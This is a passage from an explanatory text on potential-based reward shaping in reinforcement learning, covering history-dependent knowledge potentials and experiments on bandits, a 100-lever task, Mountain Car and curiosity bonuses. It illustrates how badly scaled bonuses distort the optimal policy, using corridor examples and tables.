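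The second half is harder to prove than for ordinary MDPs because rewards are part of the history, so changing a reward to build a counterexample also changes the state. The proof uses an environment with no uncertainty, where the agent chooses between two routes and F favours the worse one. It also assumes that the history records only task rewards. The agent already knows the rule for F, so shaping rewards should not count as evidence about the environment.

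The theorem also needs a limit on the size of φ. The definition allows φ to be any real-valued function, and without a limit, every bonus has the required form. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 1 each time it changes the channel on a television, and γ is 0.9. Let φ start at 0 and, after each move, equal the sum of the bonus and the previous φ, divided by 0.9. Its values are then 1.11, 2.35, 3.72 and so on, and γφ(now) − φ(before) is exactly 1 each time. The same construction works for any bonus because each history has only one predecessor.

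The last term of the telescoping sum then approaches 10 instead of 0, so the bonus can still make the agent watch television forever. Jenner and colleagues found the same problem with infinitely many states, and it arises here because even a three-cell corridor has infinitely many histories. The guarantee holds again if φ is bounded.

With a bound on φ, approximate optimality carries over too, as it does with state potentials. Lidayan and colleagues give a further bound for an algorithm that makes the best choice over a horizon of k steps. Its loss is at most

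2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max γ / (1 − γ))

where φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the task reward. For the caterpillar with its ideal potential, these are 3,000 and 150. A horizon of 100 steps therefore guarantees a loss of at most 69, compared with a best return of 600.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best way of learning for a given mixture of environments. For example, a caterpillar with γ = 0.8 should stay at the weed with or without shaping, even if its own bush is full of food. This guarantee is useful mainly in meta-reinforcement learning, where a program called the meta-learner trains a learning algorithm on many environments so that it will learn well in new ones.

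### Two-armed bandits

The first experiment tested this setting with a pair of slot machines, or arms. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, and the program assigned these probabilities at random for each new pair. The agent, a recurrent neural network, had ten pulls. Its inputs were the last arm it had pulled, whether that pull had given a reward, and the number of pulls left. A standard policy-gradient method, A2C, trained the network over many pairs.

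An agent that pulls at random loses an average of 4 in expected payouts compared with always pulling the better arm. Even the best strategy loses 0.4 on the first pull, when the agent has to guess. Without shaping, agents at first switched arms too often and gradually learned to stay with the better one.

Lidayan and colleagues therefore set φ to the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid. If the agent pulls at random, the first arm to pay is the better one 90% of the time. With γ = 0.8, pulling that arm again gives an immediate shaping reward 0.8 higher than switching to the other arm. They set φ to 0 after the tenth pull, as Grześ recommends for the end of an episode. Over ten runs, meta-learning with this potential reached low losses sooner than meta-learning without shaping and still learned the optimal strategy.

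Agents that received the pull count directly as a reward kept pulling the first arm that gave a win, even when it was the worse one. Each extra pull of that arm raises the bonus by 1 on that pull and on every later one, while the better arm's average payoff is only 0.8 higher, so staying maximizes the shaped return whatever the arm's payoff. A good learner should switch after a win followed by two losses, when the chance that it has the better arm has fallen to 10%.

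The result confirms the theorem in a case where the direct bonus was large enough to guarantee failure. A much smaller direct bonus might have helped without doing harm, but the designer would have had to find the right size. A bonus derived from the potential preserves the optimal strategy at any scale.

### One environment and many episodes

Most reinforcement learning happens in one environment, which the agent enters again and again. Its physical position resets after each episode, but its knowledge does not, so a knowledge potential carries over. For an episode of N moves, the shaped return is

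task return − φ(at the start) + γᴺφ(at the end)

Setting φ to 0 at the end would remove the last term, but it would also assign no value to what the agent had learned. The term therefore stays, so a policy that leads the agent to learn something new has an advantage.

In the corridor, let φ be the number of cells the agent has ever visited, counting G. The agent starts in cell 2, each episode lasts five moves, and an agent that reaches G waits there without further reward. Its policy can depend on how many moves are left. Going straight to G is worth 10. Visiting cells 1 and 0 before G takes all five moves and is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.56. Going straight is still better in the shaped task with this φ. If the designer multiplies the count by 4, the detour becomes better, but only until the agent has taken it once.

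| Policy | Task return | Shaped return in the first episode | Shaped return once all cells are familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 10 | 10.72 | 3.45 |
| Cells 1 and 0 first | 6.56 | 12.01 | 0.01 |

In the first episode, the detour ends with a potential of 16, compared with 8 for going straight. Once the agent has visited every cell, both policies start and end with 16, and going straight is better by 3.44, as in the original task.

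Theorem 4.3 generalises this example. If φ is bounded and never decreases, then for every ε > 0 there is a point in training after which any policy that the agent follows and that maximises the shaped return has a task return within ε of the best possible. An agent that always went straight to G would leave cells 1 and 0 unvisited, so the detour would still have the higher shaped return. But the agent can't settle on the detour, because taking it once removes its advantage.

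Both conditions on φ are necessary. Suppose φ is 40 whenever the last thing the agent saw was a noisy television picture and 0 otherwise, so φ can fall as well as rise. An agent that starts in cell 0 beside the television can end every five-move episode by watching, which adds 0.9⁵ × 40 = 23.6 to its return. Walking to G is worth 8.1, so watching is best in every episode, however long training lasts. Now suppose φ is 4 times the number of different pictures the agent has ever seen, and the television never repeats one. This φ never falls, but it has no upper limit. Five new pictures add 0.9⁵ × 20 = 11.8, which is also more than 8.1, and the agent can see five new ones in every episode.

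The theorem does not bound how long the distortion lasts, but it does limit how often large distortions can occur, since a potential that can rise by 12 in total can rise by 1 or more at most 12 times. In the corridor, the potential finishes rising within one episode, but in a large maze the agent might still be finding new rooms when training stops. Until the potential stops rising, the shaped task can favour a policy that the designer would not want.

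The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. If some end early, the factor γᴺ differs between policies, and a large φ can make finishing early look better or worse than it is. Lidayan and colleagues correct this by adding the remaining shaping rewards on the last move, as if the agent had continued for the full episode length without learning anything more.

### One hundred levers

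The second experiment had a single physical state and 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 whenever the agent pulled it. There were no episodes, and γ was 0.9. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, which can never fall or exceed 100. If the agent has tried k levers, pulling an old one earns a shaping reward of −0.1k and pulling a new one earns 0.9 − 0.1k, which is 0.9 more. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns a shaping reward of −10, so the shaping no longer favours any lever.

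The agents used DQN, with 20 random pulls at the start and fewer random pulls over the next 100. About 72 of the first 120 pulls were therefore random, and the chance that none of them hit the right lever was nearly half, so a bonus could help. Across 32 runs, agents with the potential tried more levers than agents without it and still learned to pull the right one at every step.

A third group received a bonus of 10 times the entropy of their last ten pulls, which measures how varied those pulls were. These agents alternated between the right lever and others. Pulling ten different levers earns a bonus of 10 × ln 10 ≈ 23 per pull, while the right lever earns a task reward of 10. An agent that rotated through ten levers, including the right one, would average about 24 per pull, only 1 of it from the task. As with the bandits, the rival bonus was large enough to make the wrong behaviour optimal.

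### Mountain Car

The third experiment used Mountain Car, a harder test in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step spent in the valley. The car's engine is too weak to climb out directly, so the car has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents ten times with each of four rewards.

| Added reward | Result |
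|---|---|
| None | Slower to reach the goal than with the knowledge potential |
| Current distance from the valley floor | Climbed higher early on, then avoided the goal |
| Potential equal to the current distance | Safe, but no help |
| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far | Reached the goal sooner and did not avoid it |

The direct reward was 4 times the distance, so a car more than 0.25 from the valley floor gained more from the bonus than it lost to the task's −1. Staying in the valley could then be better than finishing, as with a bonus for staying alive. Lidayan and colleagues note that this failure depends on the scale they chose.

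The potential based on the current distance removed the incentive to avoid the goal. But the car has to roll back and forth several times, and they suggest that shaping did not help because the car loses potential each time it rolls down. PPO responds to the potential over the next few dozen steps, so the rewards for climbing and the penalties for rolling back may have largely canceled out.

The greatest distance so far never decreases, even when the car rolls back, and the width of the track limits it, so Theorem 4.3 applies. The researchers smoothed the potential by moving it only halfway toward a new record at each step, because the car sometimes went further by luck than it could go reliably. Each of the 16 copies of the environment kept its own record from one episode to the next.

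This is the best evidence that a knowledge potential can help where a state potential does not. But the comparison covers only one small environment, and the measure of knowledge came from people who knew that progress in either direction was useful, even though the goal lies on one side.

### Converting a curiosity bonus

Prediction error rises and falls, so it does not meet the conditions of Theorem 4.3. Lidayan and colleagues propose replacing it with two potentials. An ordinary state potential measures how unfamiliar a state looks to a fixed model. A knowledge potential measures the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached on a fixed set of moves. Watching a noisy television can't keep raising that accuracy, so the agent has no lasting reason to watch. The designer can update the model and the set of moves between episodes, provided each set stays in use long enough for the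 accuracy to level off.

They tested this on a row of eight states with a television near the start and the task reward at the far end. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, Q-learning agents reliably ended up watching television. Agents with the two potentials found the task reward sooner than agents without a bonus, and each potential also helped on its own.

The test favoured the state potential, though. The researchers chose the fixed model by hand, and its errors were 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, where the task reward was. The potential therefore generally rose toward the goal. The errors of a model trained on the agent's own experience would not necessarily follow this pattern.

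### Whether to repay a bonus when the episode ends

PBIM, a method from Forbes and colleagues, subtracts the accumulated bonuses at the end of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues argue that this is inappropriate for a potential that measures the value of information, because what an agent observes in one episode is still useful in the next.

In the corridor, PBIM would later subtract everything the agent received for visiting cells 1 and 0, so the detour would be worth 6.56 and going straight 10. An agent that learned from complete returns would then have no reason to visit the other cells. With a knowledge potential of 4 per cell, the detour leaves the agent with 0.9⁵ × 8 = 4.72 more in shaping reward than going straight. This difference encourages exploration, but it also makes the wrong policy best in the first episode.

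The choice depends on when the designer needs the guarantee. PBIM preserves the optimal policy from the first episode, which matters if the agent does real work while it trains. A knowledge potential preserves it only once there is little left to learn, but it rewards the agent for information that may be useful later. In keeping with this, the researchers set φ to 0 after the tenth pull in the bandit experiment, because the agent would never see that pair of arms again and its knowledge of them had become useless.

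No experiment in *BAMDP Shaping* compares the two methods directly, and its test environments are much smaller than *Montezuma's Revenge*. Knowledge potentials would avoid the huge reward corrections that made PBIM fail there, but they would need a measure of knowledge that stays bounded and never falls in a game with thousands of different images. It is still unclear whether designers can find one that also guides the agent well.

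The table compares knowledge potentials with the potentials over states described earlier.

| Kind of potential | What it depends on | What it preserves | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State potential | The current physical state | The optimal policies of the environment, throughout training | Fixed and bounded; same γ as the learner; 0 at a true end of the episode |
| Revised potential | The current state and the time in training | The optimal policies of the environment, throughout training | Bounded; each state rated at the time the agent is there; both terms updated together in stored moves; 0 at a true end |
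| Knowledge potential, many environments | The whole history | The best way of learning for the given mixture of environments | Bounded; shaping rewards not treated as evidence; 0 at the end of the agent's time in an environment |
| Knowledge potential, one environment | The whole history, carried over between episodes | Eventually, the near-optimality of any policy that the agent follows and that maximises the shaped return | Bounded and never decreasing; episodes of equal length, or a correction on the last move |
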